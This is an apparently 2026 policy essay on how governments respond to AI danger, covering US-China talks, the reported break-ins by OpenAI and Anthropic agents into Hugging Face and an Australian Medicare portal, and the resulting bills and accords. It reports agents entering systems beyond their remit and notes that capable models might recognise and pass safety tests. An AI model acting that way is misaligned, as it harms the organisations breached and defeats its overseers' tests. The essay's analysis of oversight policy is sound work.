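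DuPont could replace CFCs with another product. An AI company that agrees not to build a more capable model has no similar substitute to sell, and its investors have paid for data centres expecting it to build that model. Such an agreement would hurt a few very rich companies, which can lobby, and people who would have benefited from the models, such as patients waiting for a new drug. Everyone, including people not yet born, would benefit, but only by avoiding a disaster.

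After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, President Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules for AI but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Governments accepted losses on that scale during Covid-19, but only once people were dying in large numbers.

Rivalry gives a state another reason not to hold back, because it may lose its lead if it does. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (His administration uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI in general.) Two rivals might still agree to restrain themselves, depending on how dangerous they think the race is.

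In a simple game with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to race for more powerful AI. Each state loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if both race, neither gets ahead. When the danger is serious, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if neither races, 15 per cent if one does and 20 per cent if both do. When the danger is small, each chance is a tenth as large. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

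| | Serious danger, rival restrains | Serious danger, rival races | Small danger, rival restrains | Small danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | −2 | −25 | −0.2 | −11.5 |
| Race | −5 | −20 | 8.5 | −2 |

If the danger is small, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, just as it does by free-riding on climate. If the danger is serious, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, because a state that races might destroy itself along with everyone else. In this example, a state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same once it believes that being the only one to race would add more than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

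AI could be easier for governments to deal with than climate change in one respect, because a country that builds an uncontrollable AI system suffers all of the damage it causes, while most of the damage from a country's coal falls on others. But two rival governments will hold back only if both believe in the danger and each trusts that the other is holding back too. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, even when the danger is serious. Inspections would matter most here, because they could show each side that the other had stopped.

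Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. If the United States thinks the danger is serious and China thinks it is small, or the reverse, the more worried state knows its rival will race, so it has little reason to hold back alone. A warning shot that frightens only one of them might not change what either does.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that follow-up work would continue in the trade talks. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation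 On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

Bessent led the American side in September, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Attaching AI to the trade talks helps because these are held regularly and led by powerful people, but it could also make AI safety something to bargain with. At the September summit the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. If they fall out over tariffs or rare earths, the AI talks might stop too.

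On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also wanted each side to be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because an alert would often embarrass the country that sent it, and the Soviet Union did not warn Sweden about Chernobyl even though it had good reason to.

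Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not decide on major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control in general but names no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The agreement Bessent described is still broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which was that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

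China and the United States planned to hold the next round of their AI dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

So far the talks resemble the first Chernobyl convention more than the Montreal Protocol. They cover warnings and exchanges of information, and neither country would have to build anything more slowly. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. The agreement was probably possible because it didn't restrict competition. Trump has promised to oppose any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

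Agreements that require little can still lead to ones that require more. The Vienna Convention required no cuts in CFCs, but two years later the diplomats who had worked on it produced a treaty that did. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year, and agreed to limit their missiles a decade later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But on the faster paths for AI described earlier, a decade is several times longer than governments would have to act.

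### If the problem is harder than expected

All of this assumes that slowing AI down, or testing it carefully, would be enough. Schubert's last condition for sleepwalking is that a problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought. This has happened to some extent with climate change. The PRI's forecasters expected in 2019 that technology for capturing carbon would spread only slowly, and in 2026 they described efforts to remove it from the air as faltering. Governments dealt with the easiest sources of emissions first, and those that remain have no cheap substitute. The forecasters still don't know how the world will get from nearly zero emissions to zero.

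Something similar could happen with AI. Governments might agree to test every new model for dangerous behaviour, which would cost little, and then discover that a sufficiently capable model can recognise the tests and pass them. They would then need a stronger remedy, perhaps a halt, just when AI had become more valuable and more countries could build it. An agreement that both powers accepted when it required only testing might not survive these stricter terms.

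A harder problem would also take longer to solve, and the longer a halt has to last, the less likely it is to hold. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side abandoned the agreement, the halt would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years, 60 per cent of lasting ten and 36 per cent of lasting twenty. That yearly risk would probably rise, since better software would make cheating easier and the costs of the halt would add up.

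The members of the Montreal Protocol could start with a treaty that was too weak and strengthen it later because chlorine built up over decades, scientists could measure the ozone loss every spring, and a bad year did not rule out recovery. Governments can safely take this approach to AI only while their mistakes are still reversible.

The problem could also turn out to be easier than people fear. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to make powerful systems safe, developers would have reason to use it even if their rivals refused, because they don't want to lose control of their own products. The ozone case suggests that companies look harder for a remedy when they expect to need one, as DuPont did once it expected a treaty.

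## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Past cases involving ozone, reactors and viruses are only indirect evidence of how governments will treat AI. In July 2026, governments learned that AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and what they have done since is the most direct evidence so far. The incident was a mild test, because nobody died and few people noticed any damage.

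### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The company then searched its records for similar cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's agents had also hacked other organisations' websites.

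The best-documented case is Australian. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released:

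| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of it | 92 |

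The government took about three months to learn of the danger. OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, but the agency also left the email unread for a day and a half. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that the time between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

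OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review its earlier tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the Medicare breach on its own.

### The reactions in order

The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. By 4 December, day 136, Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of the most powerful models.

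| Date | Day | Reaction | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| 15 September | 56 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill | Proposed |
| 23–24 September | 64–65 | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduce bills to ban superintelligence | Proposed |
| 29 September | 70 | President Trump and six technology executives sign an accord | Promised, voluntary |
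| 4 October | 75 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Report due in early February |
| 6 October | 77 | OpenAI apologises at a hearing in Sydney | No penalty expected |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | They take over in January |
| 10 November | 112 | Australia announces a regulator and mandatory safety rules | Promised, no draft law |

### The bills in Congress

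Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

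These rules would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that they cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason he doubted that the government could use a shutdown power fast enough to stop an intrusion. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). His doubt about speed seems right for a break-in that is over before anyone reports it. A shutdown power would be more useful against a system that kept causing harm, as long as it was still running on its developer's machines.

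The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. Companies that train the largest models would have to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and let independent organisations check their work. According to Crowell & Moring, the commerce secretary could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill could apply to models that a company had never released. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill, but it grew out of a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

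Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also had their bill ready before the incidents. The bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a powerful model before releasing it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) had attacked the bill in April because it would let the department nationalise a model that seemed too dangerous. In September the two senators told congressional leaders that the recent break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about how much damage such agents could do.

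Senate leaders of both parties were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing whether federal courts should have a role when the government wanted to block a model's release.

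The bills from Senator Sanders, an independent, and Representative Casar, a Democrat, are by far the strictest. They would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. They would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would generally apply to systems that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a level that leading developers first passed around 2023. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard. Both bills went to committees.

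Even some people who worry about superintelligence hesitated to support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI had backed the kill switch bill, but its head wanted "a more measured approach" than a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that others, including some people in the industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

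More bills followed in October and November. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Why no law followed

Disagreement about what companies should do is not the main cause of the delay. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome compulsory incident reports.

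Legislators could not agree on who should make the rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on developers in several areas. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Some Democrats about to lead House committees have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

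Party leaders had other priorities. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Trump said on 14 September that existing laws already gave the government adequate tools. Obernolte, who hoped to combine the pieces of his legislative package for a vote in December, called the process "frustratingly slow".

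### The White House accord

Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The accord leaves more of the checking to the companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

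Companies that follow the one-page document monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent evaluator to check both, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. The monitoring should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This requirement is the clearest sign that the summer's break-ins influenced the text.

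Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the US AI accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

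Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. He said its task was to keep America the world leader in AI.

### Rules that were already in force

Most of the binding American rules on the most powerful models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for these models. The best known predate the break-ins, and California enacted SB 53 almost ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. These laws have survived some federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

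The federal government can also use powers it already has. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that, according to the kill switch bill's sponsors, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because they were so good at hacking. If this is right, officials imposed a binding restriction because of what the models could do, without waiting for the attack on Hugging Face. This is good evidence for Barnett's view that governments can think ahead, though export controls mainly serve national security and do little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

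### Australia's change of course

Australia seems at first to have reacted more strongly than the United States. In December 2025 its government had dropped plans for tougher rules and said it would rely on existing laws, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). On 10 November 2026, 61 days after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Developers would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent tests of their models.

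But Albanese had already changed course. He announced mandatory national standards for AI on 15 July, according to Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026). That was six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and about two months before his office heard of the Medicare breach. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* said at the time that legislation was likely early in 2027, and in December observers still expected it in 2027.

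The breach therefore changed the contents of Australia's plans more than their timing. A government review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including deadlines for reporting AI incidents and a possible new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese accepted them all, though he described the breach's direct effects as minor.

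Australia's government has also not published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies its rules will cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody has taken enforcement action over the Medicare breach either. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

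### After the midterms

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives from January, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, they could need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

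Some supporters of a law will have more influence. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus could help Congress recognise a danger sooner, though it cannot make companies hand over evidence.

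States may act before the federal government does. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more states. If several large states pass strict laws, developers may prefer a single federal rule, and Republicans who want to protect the industry would have a reason to vote for one.

### How much of this did AI danger cause?

In the exit poll mentioned earlier, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres, taken together, a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. People who oppose data centres object to the centres' electricity use, higher bills and other local effects, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A voter could have given that answer for these reasons alone and have no opinion about AI agents that escape from a test.

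The Senate's agenda also suggests that costs mattered more. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for energy projects, which would also protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. No bill on catastrophic risk from AI had got that far. Constituents could complain to their senators about electricity costs, but none were writing to say that a break-in at Hugging Face had cost them money.

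Many people are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said it was developing "too fast", though they may have been thinking of jobs, schools or children's safety. In August, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity. The Medicare breach can't explain the Australian answers, because the public had not yet heard of it.

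Washington's quickest binding step followed a spying allegation rather than the AI incidents. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, then got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. On 16 November, 18 days after the report, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad. Members of both parties also pushed to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

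The scandal may only have sped up rules that officials already wanted, since one of the bills involved, the Chip Security Act, dates from 2025. The department could also act under powers it already had, against a rival that both parties distrust, and most of the cost fell on one company and its Chinese customers. These measures might slow AI development in China, but they do not require any American developer to make its models safer.

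Danger from AI agents clearly prompted the kill switch bill and the Australian review. It also gave new momentum to the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and Australia's standards, all of which were under way before the disclosure. It had little to do with the data-centre measures or the chip controls. Counting all these measures as reactions to dangerous AI would greatly overstate how strongly governments reacted.

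Even the renewed interest in September had several causes. Seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and other current and former employees of AI companies spoke out. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after those warnings. Amodei's essay appeared in the same week, so it is impossible to tell how much legislators were responding to the break-ins and how much to people they considered well informed.

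### How the five features scored

| Feature | What happened | Did it help the reaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The disclosure came suddenly, and a bill followed in two days | Helped attention, not enactment |
| Visibility | The cause was clear, but few people felt any harm | Helped a little |
| Trust | Insiders gave warnings, and Trump called the fears a hoax | Mixed |
| Remedies | Reporting and audits were cheap, and developers accepted them | Helped |
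| Rivalry | Leaders in Washington feared losing a race with China | Hindered |

The 136 days between the disclosure and 4 December were a short time for Congress, but at METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the length of task that the best AI models can complete would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. The United States has not yet fallen behind the unprepared government in the earlier example, which would also still have been negotiating at this point. That government would have passed its law in October 2027 and finished putting it into effect in July 2028.

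Governments depended almost entirely on the companies to learn about the incidents. Investigators did not have to argue about whether AI was responsible, because OpenAI admitted that it was. Governments therefore avoided the long search for a cause that they might face after a pandemic. A developer with less to gain from disclosure could have kept quiet, and the Australian government might then not have known there was anything to react to.

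Congress had draft remedies ready and some industry support for modest measures, but still had not passed them. This is the most discouraging part of the record for anyone who hopes that governments will act in time, because a proposal that cost developers a year of revenue would presumably face far more resistance. On the other hand, voters had suffered little, so legislators had no strong reason to settle their disputes quickly.

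Rivalry may help explain why Australia promised more than the United States did. Even Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was negotiating a safety bill, wanted safeguards that would not harm America's "ability to stay ahead". Australia has no such lead to protect, though it wants investment, and OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But comparing two countries can't show whether rivalry or some other difference was responsible. Albanese's party governs in a parliamentary system, and the agent had entered his own government's website. He has also only promised a law so far.

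### Two ways to read 2026

Legislators from both parties responded within days to an incident that hurt nobody, which can be cited as evidence that governments would react. In Hobbhahn's story, the public forgets AI accidents in a few days, but senators were still citing the 2026 incidents eight weeks later, and Australia was drawing up new penalties after 16 weeks. This looks more like what Schubert expected, since measures that seemed extreme a year or two earlier, such as giving governments shutdown powers over AI, now have sponsors in both parties.

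Congress also often takes longer than this to act after a crisis. Solender lists large bipartisan laws that followed earlier crises, including the infrastructure law, which came ten months after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the semiconductor law, which came more than two years after the Covid-19 pandemic began. On this view, it is too soon to call 2026 a failure.

A doubter can reply that Congress has shown interest in AI before and passed nothing. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private forums on AI with technology executives and other guests. The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding, but bills on election deepfakes and high-risk AI systems failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the forums' secrecy, arguing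 that voters and the press never learned why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans. Senate Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December.

The doubter's case is stronger on what governments have required. Since 21 July they have produced bills, an accord, a review and a promise of legislation, but no new binding rule that would stop a developer from running the same kind of test again. Congress can act quickly. In June 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades, about a month after a school shooting in Texas killed 21 people. But the comparison may only show that AI has not yet caused harm on that scale.

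These readings lead to different forecasts for 2027. If attention leads to laws, Congress will probably vote on mandatory incident reports and audits within a few months, since developers already accept them in principle. Republican votes would be stronger evidence of this than Democratic ones, because no bill can pass over Trump's veto without many of them. If both parties reintroduce their bills, hold hearings and are still arguing about state laws in October 2027, the United States will have reacted more slowly than the unprepared government in the example.

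Australia is a clearer test, because its government has already committed itself and no president can veto the bill. The draft law should show whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally, and the budget should show whether the regulator can hire people who understand such models. If the law passes on time but the regulator has no staff to enforce it, that would support the view that governments react mainly by passing laws they don't carry out.

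If interest in AI safety falls sharply after six months without an incident, the reaction of 2026 probably depended on a steady supply of frightening news. Pollsters could learn more by asking about rogue AI and data centres separately. If AI agents break into another government's computers, researchers can compare how long that government takes to hear of it with the 92 days it took in Australia.

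## Strong reactions that miss the danger

If a worse incident pushes Congress or another legislature into forceful action on AI, that action could still do little about the danger. A reaction's force is separate from its fit, which is how much of the danger it removes. Closing every public chatbot would be very forceful, but a developer could keep using a more capable model inside its own laboratory. Requiring developers to report how much of their research they have automated would burden them very little, and it could reveal a dangerous speed-up in time to stop it.

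A strong reaction can fail in four ways:

1. It deals with a neighbouring problem.
2. It gives officials powers that have little bearing on the danger.
3. It fades before it takes effect.
4. It speeds up the dangerous technology.

### Why governments reach for old proposals

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda in Washington, found that solutions are often developed before the government notices a problem. In his multiple streams theory, major change requires three things that develop more or less separately. Officials have to see some condition as a problem, specialists need a workable proposal, and politicians need a motive to adopt it, such as an election or a change in the public mood. A policy window opens when all three come together.

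The three streams move at different speeds. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight, but a proposal for major change may take years or decades to mature, because many people have to criticise it, revise it and get used to it. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once a window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most windows close before anyone can use them.

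Kingdon built on an older idea, the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A company that sells age checks, for example, can offer them as the answer to almost any AI scandal. An official who has spent five years wanting to restrict freely downloadable models will see the next cyberattack as a reason to do so. Both may be honest, but they have a proposal ready when a minister urgently needs one, and the people who understand the new danger may not have one.

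A strong reaction can therefore address a related problem instead of the one that prompted it. If the only finished proposals concern deepfakes and children's safety, an accident caused by a model that hid its goals may lead to a law on those subjects. But an old proposal can also suit the new problem. Two of the main bills that Congress considered after the 2026 break-ins already existed in some form, and both would let the government learn more about powerful models.

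Kingdon's theory is better at explaining a reaction afterwards than at predicting one, since almost any failure can be attributed to streams that did not meet. Cairney considers its flexibility a weakness as well as a strength. He also lists exceptions, in which governments import a finished policy from abroad or, in rare crises, the old ideas and their advocates lose all credibility. Politicians may also choose a solution too vague to carry out. Australia's promise of an AI regulator could turn out to be one, because the government announced it without a draft law.

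### How much of the Patriot Act was new

The Patriot Act is a good test of the theory because Congress passed it in about six weeks. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, gave Congress a draft on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks. Three weeks later, Patrick Leahy, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, went through an early Senate version of the bill in a floor speech and traced several provisions to earlier laws and bills (Leahy, 2001, in *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001*).

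| Provision | Earlier history |
|---|---|
| Definition of domestic terrorism | Very similar to one in an amendment that the Senate set aside in 1995 |
| Wiretaps that follow a person between phones in intelligence cases | Criminal investigators had a similar power from 1986 |
| Changes to the law on computer crime | The Senate had passed them in the previous Congress |
| Tighter rules on biological agents | Borrowed from a bill in the previous Congress |
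| Counter-terrorism fund | In a bill from August 2001 |
| More money for victims of crime | In a bill already before the Senate |

The 1995 amendment would also have allowed emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. Ashcroft, then a senator, voted to set it aside. Orrin Hatch, a fellow Republican, said he did not think Congress should expand the wiretap laws any further. By October 2001, the politics had changed much more than the proposals, and both men were pressing for broader surveillance powers.

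Leahy's examples do not show what share of the Act was old, and some measures, such as tripling the number of border staff in the northern states, addressed weaknesses that the attacks had made urgent. But people on both sides noticed that the bill revived old proposals. PBS (2001) quotes James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, calling the Justice Department's original draft "a wish list" of things it had previously failed to get. A law professor recalls in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. The administration also used the moment outside Congress. In October 2001 Ashcroft encouraged agencies to refuse requests for public records, a policy that the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights says officials had planned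 well before the attacks.

### Did the Patriot Act fit the threat?

Ashcroft's draft would have labelled more than 40 federal crimes as terrorism, whatever the circumstances. Leahy pointed out that a teenager who recklessly damaged NASA's website by flooding it with messages could have faced life in prison. Congress shortened the list and reserved the heaviest penalties for crimes that killed people.

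Some of the surviving powers applied to much more than terrorism. By 2003 the Justice Department was using them against ordinary criminals, according to The Washington Times (2003), and a spokesman said it would use any tools available, within reason, to prosecute violations of any law. A power can therefore be useful to the people who asked for it even if it does little about the danger that led Congress to grant it.

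Critics' more serious complaint was that the Act intruded on people's liberties without dealing effectively with terrorism. In 2003 a congressional inquiry described the intelligence agencies as stunningly inept at following up clues before the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*. If the agencies had failed to use the information they already had, the power to collect more would not have solved the problem. The Act's least dramatic provisions probably addressed the problem best. They made it easier for agencies to share information and let the FBI hire translators quickly at a time when the bureau was advertising on television for Arabic speakers.

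The Act's defenders thought the critics exaggerated. *Civil Liberty and the Response to Terrorism* (Rosenzweig 2004) argues that they mistook the potential for abuse for actual abuse. It notes that the Justice Department's inspector general had found no case of the Act being used to violate civil liberties. Even Russ Feingold, the only senator who voted against the Act, said he supported 90 per cent of it. Rosenzweig thought the country could not do without the powers, so he proposed oversight to guard against abuse.

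Later evidence went against the Act's defenders on some important points. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had misused a type of secret demand for records that the Act had made easier to issue. In 2014 a federal privacy watchdog studied the government's mass collection of phone records, which relied on one section of the Act. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The phone records programme shows that a government can run a large and intrusive programme for years without much effect on the danger, though it doesn't show that the whole Act failed.

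### How attention fades

The Justice Department also drafted a sequel to the Patriot Act, which would have made it easier to hold suspects and created a DNA database of people linked to terrorist groups. By the summer of 2003, less than two years after the attacks, it was losing support in Congress.

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that public interest in most domestic problems rises and then fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that a quick solution exists. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would require, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They then become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. Finally, the issue enters a long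 period in which interest revives only now and then.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it had three features: only a minority suffers from it, usually less than 15 per cent of the population; its causes bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority; and it is not exciting, or no longer is. The AI break-ins of 2026 match this description closely. Hardly anyone suffered, many people use AI every day, and television viewers will find the tenth break-in less exciting than the first. An AI disaster that directly hurt most people would not match it.

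Fading alarm matters because a law takes time to work. The unprepared government in the earlier example takes 15 months to pass its law and nine more to put it into effect. Legislators who were frightened in the first month have to vote for inspectors' salaries long afterwards, when voters have lost interest but the companies facing inspection are still paying lobbyists.

But Downs observed that agencies created at the height of public interest almost always survive its decline. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlasted the enthusiasm for America's War on Poverty, though with far less money than it needed. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five policy areas where the paper could compare the periods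 before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Governments also tended to replace organisations rather than abolish them.

Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that reorganising an agency can change very little about what it does, so their count is only a rough measure of effort. Still, it suggests that a poorly designed AI agency would probably outlast the alarm that led to its creation. Whether that helped or hurt would depend on whether a later government gave the agency a better task or the agency kept defending the wrong one.

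### Sputnik and the decision to speed up

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It harmed nobody, but Americans feared that a country able to launch a satellite could also launch a nuclear warhead at them. The American response was strong, lasting and fairly quick.

| Date | Measure | Days since Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1958 | The United States launches its first satellite | 119 |
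| 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department sets up an agency for advanced research, now called DARPA | 126 |
| 29 July 1958 | President Eisenhower signs the law creating the space agency NASA | 298 |
| 2 September 1958 | He signs the National Defense Education Act | 333 |

Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before. By 1968 its budget was about a dozen times what it had been before Sputnik, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*. Distillations reports that NASA received $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 per cent of the federal budget.

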